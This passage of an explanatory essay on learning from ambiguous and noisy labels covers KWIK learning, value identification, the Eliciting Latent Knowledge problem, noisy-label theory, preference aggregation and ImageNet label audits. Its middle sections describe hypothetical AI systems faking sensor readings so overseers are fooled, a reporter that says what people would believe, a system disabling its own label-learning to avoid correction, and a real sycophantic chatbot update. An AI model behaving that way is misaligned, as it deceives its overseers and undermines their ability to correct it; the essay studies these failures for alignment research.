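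Taylor and colleagues review several methods that might help. In active learning, a program keeps a set of rules that fit its data and requests labels that would eliminate some of them. A stricter version is the "knows what it knows" framework, or KWIK, which Li, Littman and Walsh published in 2008. A KWIK learner answers only when all its remaining rules agree. Otherwise it returns a symbol for "I don't know," and a person supplies the label.

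Given the table of cats, a KWIK learner would start with the four rules. For a cat in a garden, two rules give the label "cat" (the one about cats, and the one that needs at least one feature) and two give "no cat". The learner would ask, and the answer "cat" would eliminate the "indoors" and "both" rules. The remaining two give different labels for an empty kitchen, so the learner would ask again, and the answer "no cat" would leave only the rule that the developer meant. Every question eliminates at least one rule. If the person's labels are right, a learner that starts with k rules, one of them correct, therefore asks at most k − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer.

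The guarantee depends on the starting list of rules. If the right rule isn't on it, the learner can discard the good approximations one by one and then make confident predictions from a bad one. If the list contains every possible rule, the remaining rules disagree about every unlabelled kind of example, so the learner needs a label for each. With thirty yes-or-no features, that could mean about a billion labels. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK methods only for simple lists, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few dimensions. One variant works in some cases where no rule on the list is exactly right, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

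Other methods give weaker guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, under certain assumptions about the data. Taylor and colleagues think this is too low where a single mistake could be very serious. They also warn that ordinary neural networks are notoriously overconfident, so a developer can't rely on a network's own probabilities to decide when to ask a person. A network that had learned to detect brightness instead of tanks could assign high probability to a wrong answer about a tank photographed in different weather from the tanks in its training data.

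Even a learner that recognises ambiguity has to decide which questions to ask first. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether the happy-looking things need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. A system with only the labels to go on has no basis for asking about brains first, although people can see at once that brains matter more than wind or elevation.

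Arbital, a website of articles on AI alignment, describes another way to waste questions. A program that already classifies pictures by brightness might look for the exact boundary by showing its user random patterns of intermediate brightness. The user answers "not a tank" each time, because none of the patterns shows a tank. The program then sets the boundary so that only very bright pictures count as tanks, which makes the wrong concept more precise. To ask more useful questions, it would have to detect that the original photographs also fit a different concept.

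Arbital suggests some ways to check whether the labels fit more than one concept. A developer could block the concept the program found and see whether it can learn a different one from the same labels. In the table of cats, a program barred from using "indoors" would have to find something else, perhaps the cat. Or the program could generate new examples of its concept, to test whether they differ from the labelled ones. If it had learned brightness, it might generate random bright images that look nothing like photographs of tanks, which would suggest that brightness had left something out. But two sets of pictures nearly always differ in many ways, and someone would still have to pick out the differences that matter.

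Soares also proposes studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, and cites work by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues. A child who hears three horses called "horse" can guess that the word doesn't cover all animals, because three animals picked at random would rarely all be horses. This reasoning may not help with happiness. If nearly everything that looks happy is a happy person, the examples would probably all be happy people whether the label meant being happy or only looking happy.

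Asking the operator can also produce a wrong label. If a powerful system finds a moral argument that is invalid but persuasive enough, and asks its operator whether the argument is valid, the operator will label it valid. Soares also points out that the system may have no reason to ask. If it currently gives high ratings to worlds full of imitation people, and predicts that new labels would lower those ratings, its highest-rated action could be to disable the part that learns from labels. He wants the initial design to rate such actions poorly, but in 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for doing so.

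### When the things labelled disappear from the model

The labels for Soares's diamond maker referred to carbon atoms, which were no longer in the system's model after it adopted a more accurate theory of physics. A person would say that carbon atoms still exist and that each has a nucleus with six protons. Soares suggests that a system might reach the same conclusion by working out what the labels described and linking them to its new model each time the model improved. He thinks the system would need models with several levels, because people rarely describe their surroundings in terms of atoms and their goals concern the higher levels.

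Reattaching the labels can introduce a new ambiguity. Natural carbon comes in forms with different numbers of neutrons. An atomic model without neutrons treats them all alike, so its labels fit "nuclei with six protons" and "nuclei with six protons and six neutrons" equally well. For diamond, most people would readily choose the first. Choosing between definitions of a person could be much harder once a system models people as cells or particles, and the labellers could not have settled it in advance because their terms did not make the distinction.

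### What is true and what a person would believe

All the remedies so far assume that a person can supply the missing label. Taylor and colleagues describe a case in which a person can't. Developers train a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a human who marks the readings from real food as good. These labels fit both "there is food in the room" and "the camera, the scale and the human all indicate food". The system may find a way to make an object that weighs the right amount and looks like a sandwich both on camera and to the human. The human would approve this fake, so they can't provide the label that would distinguish the two concepts.

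Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed this into a more precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the plan that scores best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place.

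To predict that video, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it would also answer truthfully in harder cases.

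Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the world into terms people use. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| Situation | Person's answer: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief gives up in full view | yes | yes | yes |
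| The thief leaves with the diamond on camera | no | no | no |
| The thief takes it behind an undetectable fake image | yes (wrong) | no | yes |

Training can use only cases like the top two, so both reporters get the same penalty. The bottom case would separate them, but people would label it wrongly. A KWIK learner would detect the disagreement and request a label, and that label would eliminate the direct translator. Honest mistakes in the easy cases also favor the human simulator. If people get 100 out of 10,000 training answers wrong, a perfect human simulator reproduces all 100 mistakes and gets a lower penalty than the direct translator.

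Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, which might help. They don't want to depend on this because a more capable system might find plans that fool every sensor, and because people would be using the cameras to defend against the AI they had installed to protect the diamond.

Their argument shows that the labels do not determine whether training produces the translator or the human simulator. That would depend on inductive bias, and they had no argument that it would favour the translator. They find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already has a model of the scene that the reporter could use. But they look for methods that succeed even in the worst case, so they count a plausible counterexample against a method regardless of how likely it is.

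*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the central difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and relates it to the problem in the diamond maker. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag, while the predictor may record what occupies each point in space. The translator has to connect these two descriptions, whereas the simulator needs only the predicted video and a model of how people interpret it.

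The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later reviewed suggestions from outside researchers. Some of these used extra tasks that involved predicting people, to expose a reporter that contained a model of a human. The center's counterexample is a human simulator too scrambled to help with those tasks, so developers who used this method still couldn't tell which reporter they had.

### Do language models already have the concept?

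A learner may know more about people than Soares's examples suggest. In a comment on Arbital's article, Christiano wrote that a moderately sophisticated system could probably predict what a human would say about two proposed ways of classifying an unfamiliar picture. If so, the difficulty would be motivating the system to act on the concept, which it could already work out. Soares had allowed for something similar in 2015, when he wrote that a system with a good model of people might already have the data to infer that they care more about brains than about breezes.

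Large language models strengthened this objection. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably on the way to adequately solving what MIRI called value identification, which means specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. Yudkowsky had once illustrated the difficulty with a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and might do it by throwing her out. GPT-4 generally followed instructions as people meant them and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about its answers, but he expected that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the value function.

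According to Barnett's summary, MIRI's writers reply that they had always expected an AI to understand human values, and that the difficult part was to make it pursue them. He quotes Soares recalling that "the hard bit is in making it care". Soares does make this argument in the 2015 paper, where he compares the AI to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and see no reason to give up contraceptives. But he also writes there that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is no easy task, and Barnett quotes a later version of that sentence. Barnett seems right that MIRI's writers expected both parts to be hard. He also quotes an acknowledgement from their side that they had not predicted such good language ability so early.

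Labels could also reach further than Soares feared. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the 2025 paper that discussed preferences people never get to show, argues that a person's values are connected, so a system can infer some of them from others. If somebody values her health and dislikes pain, for example, a system could predict which of two future cancer treatments she would prefer, even though nobody has labelled either. A language model's training text describes many such connections, so the model would probably need no label to learn that a mechanical figure isn't happy.

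This answers the version of the problem in which the learner lacks the intended concept. It helps less with the two-reporter version, because a model that has learned from human writing also has concepts of what people approve of and what they can be talked into believing. Labels from people fit these concepts too, and training has to select the right one. The case for Barnett's value function also depends on how developers use it. He considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement, and that standard may be enough for checking a handful of proposals. But if a system searches millions of plans for the one the function rates highest, even very rare mistakes matter.

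The sycophantic ChatGPT update may be an everyday example of the gap between understanding a value and pursuing it. The model could probably have explained why a friend shouldn't encourage impulsive decisions, but it encouraged them itself after training that partly rewarded users' approval.

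## Theory: how wrong labels change what is learned

A KWIK learner asks for a label whenever its remaining rules disagree, and a single wrong label can make it discard the right rule. Other training methods tolerate wrong labels better, but how well depends on the kind of error. A random label error occurs by chance, whatever the example looks like, as when a labeller's finger slips. A systematic label error recurs on a recognisable kind of example, so a program can learn to repeat it.

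### Errors that occur at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed random errors using the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. During her training she searches every traveller. Occasionally she overlooks a stash, or catches an innocent person carrying contraband that someone else hid in their luggage. Angluin and Laird assumed that she mislabels each traveller with the same probability e, independently of the others.

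With perfect labels, the official could discard every rule that got a traveller wrong. With a few wrong labels, that might leave her with no rules at all. She should instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. If a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers, it should therefore disagree with this share of the labels:

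d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. A perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, a rule that is wrong about 5% of travellers disagrees with 14%, and a rule that is wrong about 20% disagrees with 26%. If 40% of labels are wrong, the three figures are 40%, 41% and 44%. The most accurate rule still disagrees least, and this holds whenever the fraction of wrong labels, e, is below one-half. But the gaps between the rules are multiplied by 1 − 2e. Chance variation in a measured rate falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed to detect the gaps grows as 1/(1 − 2e)².

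Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the bound in full. If the official has N rules to choose from, will accept an error rate of up to t, and will accept a probability c of ending up with a worse rule, this many examples are enough:

m = 2 ln(2N/c) / (t²(1 − 2e)²)

Angluin and Laird's official wants to be right at least 80% of the time and to be 98% sure of getting such a rule, so t is 0.2 and c is 0.02. If she has 1,000 rules to choose from, the formula gives:

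| Share of labels flipped | Multiple of the error-free number | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 576 |
| 10% | about 1.6 | 900 |
| 40% | 25 | 14,392 |
| 49% | 2,500 | about 1.4 million |

When 50% of the labels are wrong, they contain no information, so no number of examples is enough. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but Laird had already calculated in 1987 that fewer would be enough.

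The official doesn't need to know e in advance. The right rule disagrees with a share e of the labels. If that rule is on her list and she has enough examples, the lowest disagreement rate she finds will be close to e. For the same reason, a perfect cat recogniser would appear to have a 10% test error if labellers had randomly flipped 10% of the test labels.

Anyone who can afford more labels can therefore compensate for random error fairly cheaply. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of their preference labels were random answers. Half of those would be right by chance, leaving 5% of the labels wrong. By this formula, that error rate would require about 1.23 times as many comparisons as error-free labels would.

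The formula assumes that the learner picks its rule by counting disagreements. Neural networks usually minimise a different penalty, for which random errors can do more harm. The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that every example is equally likely to get a wrong label. Diochnos points out that human experts may find some examples harder than others, especially those near the boundary between two categories.

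Even when error rates vary, the right rule has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels as long as labellers get each kind of item right more than half the time. Angluin and Laird give an example where this condition fails. There are two kinds of item, and the right label for both is "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of the items, and 60% of its labels are wrong. The second makes up the other 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. The right rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels. A rule that answers "no" for only the first kind disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner will choose it, even though fewer than half of all the labels are wrong.

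### Correcting for known error rates

Labellers may also make one kind of mistake more often than its opposite. For example, they might miss the cat in 30% of the photographs that contain one, but write "cat" on only 10% of those that don't. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to train on such labels if the developer knows both rates. The method changes the penalty for each label so that the effects of the mistakes cancel out on average.

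Let a be the share of cats labelled "no cat", and b the share of other photographs labelled "cat". Let C be the ordinary penalty for the program's answer if the label is "cat", and N the penalty if it is "no cat". The corrected penalties are:

for the label "cat": ((1 − b)C − aN) / (1 − a − b)

for the label "no cat": ((1 − a)N − bC) / (1 − a − b)

If the program gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat, C is about 0.11 and N about 2.30. With a at 0.3 and b at 0.1, the corrected penalties are about −0.99 and 2.67. A photograph that does show a cat has a 70% chance of receiving −0.99 and a 30% chance of receiving 2.67. The average is 0.11, the same penalty a correct label would give. For a photograph without a cat, the average is 2.30, again the same as with a correct label. But the corrected penalties are more extreme than the originals, so the average takes more examples to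 settle, particularly when a + b is close to 1.

Without a correction, the program would answer "cat" too rarely. If a blurred photograph has a probability p of showing a cat, the chance that it is labelled "cat" is 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds one-half only when p is more than two-thirds. Clear photographs would be unaffected. A developer can fix the threshold more simply by counting each disagreement with the label "cat" 1.5 times as much as a disagreement with "no cat". In a test on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

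With more than two categories, the developer needs a table of how often labellers give each label to examples of each true category. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) suggests filling it in from knowledge of the subject or a statistical estimate. Methods that estimate the rates from the noisy labels alone must also assume, roughly, that each category has some examples that could not belong to any other.

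The correction also treats errors within a category as random. That would be a mistake if labellers nearly always missed cats behind curtains and never missed cats on sofas, because a single error rate of 30% would be wrong for both groups.

### Mistakes that labellers share

Suppose labellers call every smooth snake (harmless) an adder (venomous). The error rate is 100% for smooth snakes and zero for adders, so 1 − a − b is zero and the correction formula would divide by zero. The labels no longer distinguish the two species.

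If labellers call 60% of smooth snakes adders, a developer who knows the rate can correct for it. Without that correction, the program will tend to learn whichever name is more common in its labels for smooth snakes, and more data makes that name more likely to be the wrong one. With one labelled photograph of a smooth snake, the chance that "adder" is the more common name is 60%. With 11 photographs it is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. If the error rate were 40%, these would be the program's chances of learning the right name.

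A few systematic errors can therefore do more damage than many random ones. Labellers can teach a program the wrong answer for 5% of all examples by mislabelling only a little over half of them, or about 2.5% of the whole set. Diochnos proves a result of this kind for deliberate tampering with labels, but honest mistakes on the same examples would have the same effect. A developer who knows only the overall error rate can't tell whether the errors are harmless.

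She can't find the snake mistake by studying the labels either, because the same photographs and labels could have come from accurate labellers and a species of adder that varies widely in appearance. Diochnos presents a proof by Kearns and Li that this kind of ambiguity limits all learning methods. In the proof, two rules agree about a common kind of example, which makes up 95% of cases, and disagree about a rare kind. An adversary replaces just under 5% of the training examples with rare ones that carry the wrong label. The rare kind then appears with each label equally often, whichever rule is right. Because the data are identical in both cases, no method can reliably choose between the rules, however many examples it has.

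Even the result about random errors needs an assumption to rule out such a double. Angluin and Laird note that if labels have an error rate above one-half under one rule, they are equally good evidence for the opposite rule with an error rate below one-half. If 30% of the labels are wrong according to one rule, 70% are wrong according to its opposite. The official can dismiss the opposite rule only because she assumes that most labels are right. That assumption is usually safe for luggage searches, but it fails for the smooth snakes. An expert who examined some of the snakes could find the mistake, because her evidence would not depend on the labels.

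### Separating what people want from how they err

What a person wants cannot be observed directly, so it has to be inferred from what the person does and says. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this evidence can never be enough by itself. They describe a person using a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and bad habits. An observer has to work out both from the behaviour alone.

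Take a woman who orders dessert every evening. Her behaviour fits at least four accounts:

- She wants dessert and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid dessert and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and orders out of habit.
- She wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Watching a person for longer would not help, since the proof already covers an observer who knows what she would do in every situation. If she says she regrets eating dessert, that is also behaviour, which some planner would explain. Mindermann and Armstrong also use an earlier theorem to show how much a system could lose by acting on a guess. Whatever the system does, some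 reward function that fits the person's behaviour would leave it short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify her values. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner. Any such program can be used to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The account on which she wants to do exactly what she does needs only a few more lines than the behaviour program, so it is always among the simplest. Any account can also be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. This adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish her values from their exact opposite.

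They also conjecture that the accounts people would find reasonable are much more complicated than these degenerate ones. A reasonable account would have to include, for example, how much the last digits of a person's social security number influence what she will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument for the conjecture is informal, and their results about simplicity depend on which programming languages count as reasonable, but the result about opposites does not need the conjecture.

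The theorems also apply to labels, because choosing reply A is a form of behaviour. They are less alarming in practice than they sound, since every reward model is trained with some assumptions about people. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that labellers pick the reply they value more at least half the time, which rules out the reversed account. This assumption does not correct mistakes that most labellers make. If they regularly choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the reward model will treat confidence as something they value.

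Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make, so people must share such assumptions. A language model might learn many of them from human writing, which gives some support to Barnett's optimism. Its developers would then be assuming that people's ordinary judgements about one another's mistakes are the right ones to use.

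### Pooling people who want different things

Labels can mislead even when no labeller makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from reply A compared with reply B, and 40% lose 5 units. If everyone votes honestly, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts A's score about 0.41 above B's, and a program trained to raise the score will learn to produce A. But choosing A over B changes the average benefit by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 units per person.

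*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled preferences would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which would slightly help the majority but badly harm the students who need the money.

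Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the user's income in this example, the labeller's mood, or the instructions she was following. They prove that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it would win against the other replies.

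With two replies, this is the same as majority vote, but adding a third can change the result. Suppose 60% of labellers rank the replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although most labellers still prefer A to B and nobody prefers C to B. So the ranking of A and B depends partly on which other replies the developer includes.

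The rule also gives labellers a reason to lie, as voting theorists have long known. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. A contractor paid by the hour may not care enough to do this, but users who know their ratings will shape a product might.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs of replies drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give every reply any score. Real projects have limited data, and their replies come from particular models that produce some kinds of reply far more often than others. The Borda count is therefore an idealised description of what a real reward model learns.

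Under mild conditions, the ranking does match average benefit when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every reply. Labellers who broadly agree but whose judgments vary a little at random might come close to this. Rich and poor students don't fit this case because their disagreement is concentrated on replies about money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average order from comparisons alone. In the example of A and B, if 60% of people instead gained 5 units from A and 40% lost 1, the votes would be the same, but the average effect would be +2.6 instead of −1.4. Developers could ask people how strong their preferences are, but they would then have to decide how to compare one person's units with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that the average is always the better target, and they warn that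 catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They looked for the effects of hidden context in preference labels published by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Labellers had chosen the more helpful reply in half the pairs and the more harmless reply in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

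| Labels used for training | How often the harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels had no record of which question each labeller had answered, and it gave the harmful reply a higher score a quarter of the time. To reduce such failures, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each reply a range of possible scores, which is wide where labels conflict. Judging replies by the bottom of their range cut the failures to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. The method can find disagreement that nobody recorded, but it relies on comparisons, so it can't show how strongly people felt.

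### Labellers who see part of the outcome

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, the labeller knows something that the reward model doesn't. The operator whose friend is in hiding has the opposite problem, because the system knows where the friend is and the operator has only a report. Even an operator who distrusts the report would give the better label to the plan that abandons the friend. Suppose the operator values the friend's safety at 10 and the extra comforts at 1, and thinks a report that the friend is safe has a probability p of being true. If both plans produce that report, the operator expects 10p from the plan that protects the friend and 10p + 1 from the plan that abandons the friend, whatever p is, although the true values are 10 and 1. The system would also get a worse label for honestly reporting that the friend is in danger, because that report would lower the operator's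 estimate.

Labels based on beliefs can also favour wasteful reassurance. Suppose the operator values the friend's safety at 10, and the friend is safe, but the operator puts the probability of that at 0.7. A daily telephone call would raise the probability to 1, but would use resources that the operator values at 2. The operator expects a value of 7 without the call and 8 with it, and so gives the call the better label. Leaving aside the operator's peace of mind, the true values are 10 without the call and 8 with it.

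A developer who knew what labellers believed could correct for some of this, much as Natarajan and colleagues correct for known error rates. Suppose the operator thinks the friend is 90% likely to be safe after a good report and 20% likely after a bad one. The expected values are 9 and 2, a difference of 7. Dividing 7 by the difference in probability, 0.7, gives 10, the value the operator places on the friend's safety. If the operator believed the same thing after either report, both differences would be zero and the calculation would be impossible, as it was for the snakes.

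The corrected figure measures how much the operator values safety, but not whether the friend is safe under a new plan. To determine that, the system would have to score plans using its own information about the friend, which again raises Christiano and colleagues' problem of getting a truthful reporter. The developer would also need to find out what labellers believed when they chose, but a preference label records only the choice.

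## Audits of finished datasets: how many labels are wrong

A developer who knows how often labellers mistake one category for another can correct for those errors. To learn those rates, somebody has to check the finished labels against better evidence. Researchers have done this repeatedly for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by subject. Its 1,000-category version became the standard test of image recognition after 2010. Auditors mostly study that version's validation set of 50,000 images, which researchers use to test their programs because the organisers keep the labels of the official test set secret.

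### How ImageNet got its labels

An older competition, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010, so a small group of people could label them all. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that this was no longer feasible with 1,000 categories and more than a million images.

ImageNet's creators started with the labels and looked for pictures to match. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and entered each category's synonyms into several search engines in several languages. Some queries added the name of a broader category, as in "whippet dog". Each picture that stayed in the collection was labeled with the category whose query had found it.

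Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then checked the pictures. They saw a description of one category and a grid of candidate pictures, and selected every picture that contained such an object, even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. A picture stayed in the dataset if a convincing majority selected it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that the workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other categories were.

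A check like this removes photos of cat food tins from the cat category, but it works less well on similar categories. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. A worker who sees the wrong terrier under a breed name, and doesn't know that the other 23 breeds are also categories, will probably accept it, so the image keeps the breed name under which the search engine returned it.

A single label also suits some photographs poorly because they show several objects. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a window shade and two items of clothing, all of which are ImageNet categories. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes the label in such cases as one of many equally valid descriptions, so the choice of label reflects the labelling procedure more than the picture.

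Tsipras and colleagues measured how common this is in 10,000 validation images. They used ten recognition models to generate possible labels, and workers rejected the implausible ones. Other workers then picked one label for each object and named the main object. These workers found objects from at least two categories in 2,156 images. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that did not match ImageNet's label. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform.

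Recognition models still gave ImageNet's label for these 650 images much more often than random choice among the objects would produce. Nothing in such a picture makes the helmet a better answer than the uniform, so the models must have learned some pattern in the dataset, perhaps that images labeled "pickelhaube" often show uniforms while images labeled "military uniform" rarely show helmets. Models scored about 10% lower on images with several objects than on the whole set, but the gap almost vanished when Tsipras and colleagues counted the name of any object in the picture as correct.

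### Confident learning

Checking every image against 1,000 categories is expensive. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a recognition model to decide which labels people should check. Their method, confident learning, looks for labels that contradict a confident prediction. It has five steps:

1. For every image, compute the probability of each category, using a model that did not train on that image.
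2. For each category, average the probability that the model gives it on the images that carry its label. This average is the category's threshold.
3. Count an image labelled "cat" as a probable fox if its probability of "fox" reaches the fox threshold. If several categories reach their thresholds, use the most probable.
4. Scale the counts up to cover all the images with each label, and add together the estimated mistakes.
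5. If the total is k, flag k images, starting with those where the given label's probability falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

Suppose 100 photographs are labelled "cat" and 100 are labelled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.8 for cats and 0.6 for foxes. A photograph labelled "cat" with probabilities of 0.30 for cat and 0.65 for fox counts as a probable fox. One with 0.45 and 0.55 reaches neither threshold and is not counted. If 72 of the photographs labelled "cat" count as cats and 8 as foxes, then 8 of the 80 counted are probable foxes, and the method estimates that 10% of all the photographs labelled "cat" show foxes. If it estimates that 5% of the photographs labelled "fox" show cats, the estimated total is 15 mistakes, and people check the 15 photographs most likely to be mislabelled instead of all 200.

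Separate thresholds help because models are less confident about some categories than others. But like the correction for known error rates, the method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true category. It can also miss mistakes that the model has learned. If a model has learned to label smooth snakes as adders, its predictions will match the labels of people who make the same mistake, and the method won't flag those labels.

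Applied to ImageNet's validation set, the method flagged 5,440 images. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each and said whether it showed the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, Northcutt and colleagues counted an error. This gave 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the set:

| What most of the five workers chose | Images |
|---|---|
| The model's suggestion | 1,428 |
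| Both labels | 597 |
| Neither label | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

The workers upheld the original label on the other 2,524 flagged images, so only slightly more than half of the model's flags were correct. Northcutt and colleagues ran the same procedure on nine other datasets of images, text and sound. Their estimates of the error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles from an online game. The crowd checks cost about $1,600 in total.

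To find errors the method had missed, experts reviewed 934 flagged images and 1,000 unflagged ones. They spent 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' 5, and looked up unfamiliar categories. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, that 16% adds about 14 percentage points to the original 6%, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that closer to 20% of the labels were wrong.

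Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 recognition models on the whole set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 images where workers preferred the label suggested by ResNet-50. On those images, NASNet-large, a big network, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that bigger networks learn more of the labellers' systematic errors. The comparison may also favour networks that resemble ResNet-50, because its predictions were used to select the suspicious images and propose the corrections.

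### Relabelling every image

In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues reported in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that they had relabelled the whole validation set. They trained seven annotators in house and gave them related categories in groups, such as birds or terriers, so that the annotators would know the alternatives. Before labelling a group, each annotator looked through its pictures and wrote down what every category contained. The annotators then drew a box around each object they noticed and gave it one or more labels, with a model's suggestions listed on the screen.

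| Categories found in the image | Original label among them | Original label absent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

The original label is wrong for 6,036 images, or about 12% of the set, which is the total of the right-hand column. These include the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. In the set as a whole, 33.3% of images have several valid labels, and the original label is usually one of them. Only 57% have a single valid label that matches the original.

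Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Spotting others takes knowledge that the crowd workers lacked. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. More votes from people looking at the picture could not have settled which snake it was. Volkov and colleagues settled it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

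The three headline figures for ImageNet come from different searches and different definitions of an error.

| Check | Images examined | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd | The 5,440 flagged | Fewer than three of five workers chose the original label alone | 6% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | A sample of flagged and unflagged | Experts chose anything other than the original label alone | about 20% |
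| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 | The original label was not among those found | 12% |

The 6% leaves out every mistake that the model did not flag. The 20% includes images for which the experts chose "both", meaning that the original label was right but incomplete. These images account for 9.1 of the 16 percentage points among the unflagged images. Excluding all "both" images, the experts' figures imply an error rate of roughly 9% for the whole set, much closer to Volkov and colleagues' 12%.

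Even two studies that use the same definition can disagree about particular images. *Are we done with ImageNet?* had already produced new labels for the validation set, known as ReaL, by asking people to accept or reject categories that models proposed. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied one rule to both relabellings, excluding images that Volkov and colleagues' labellers were unsure about. The resulting error rates are fairly similar, with 11.1% of the original labels wrong according to the newer relabelling and 15.7% according to ReaL. But the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, which implies that only about 6% of the labels are wrong according to both.

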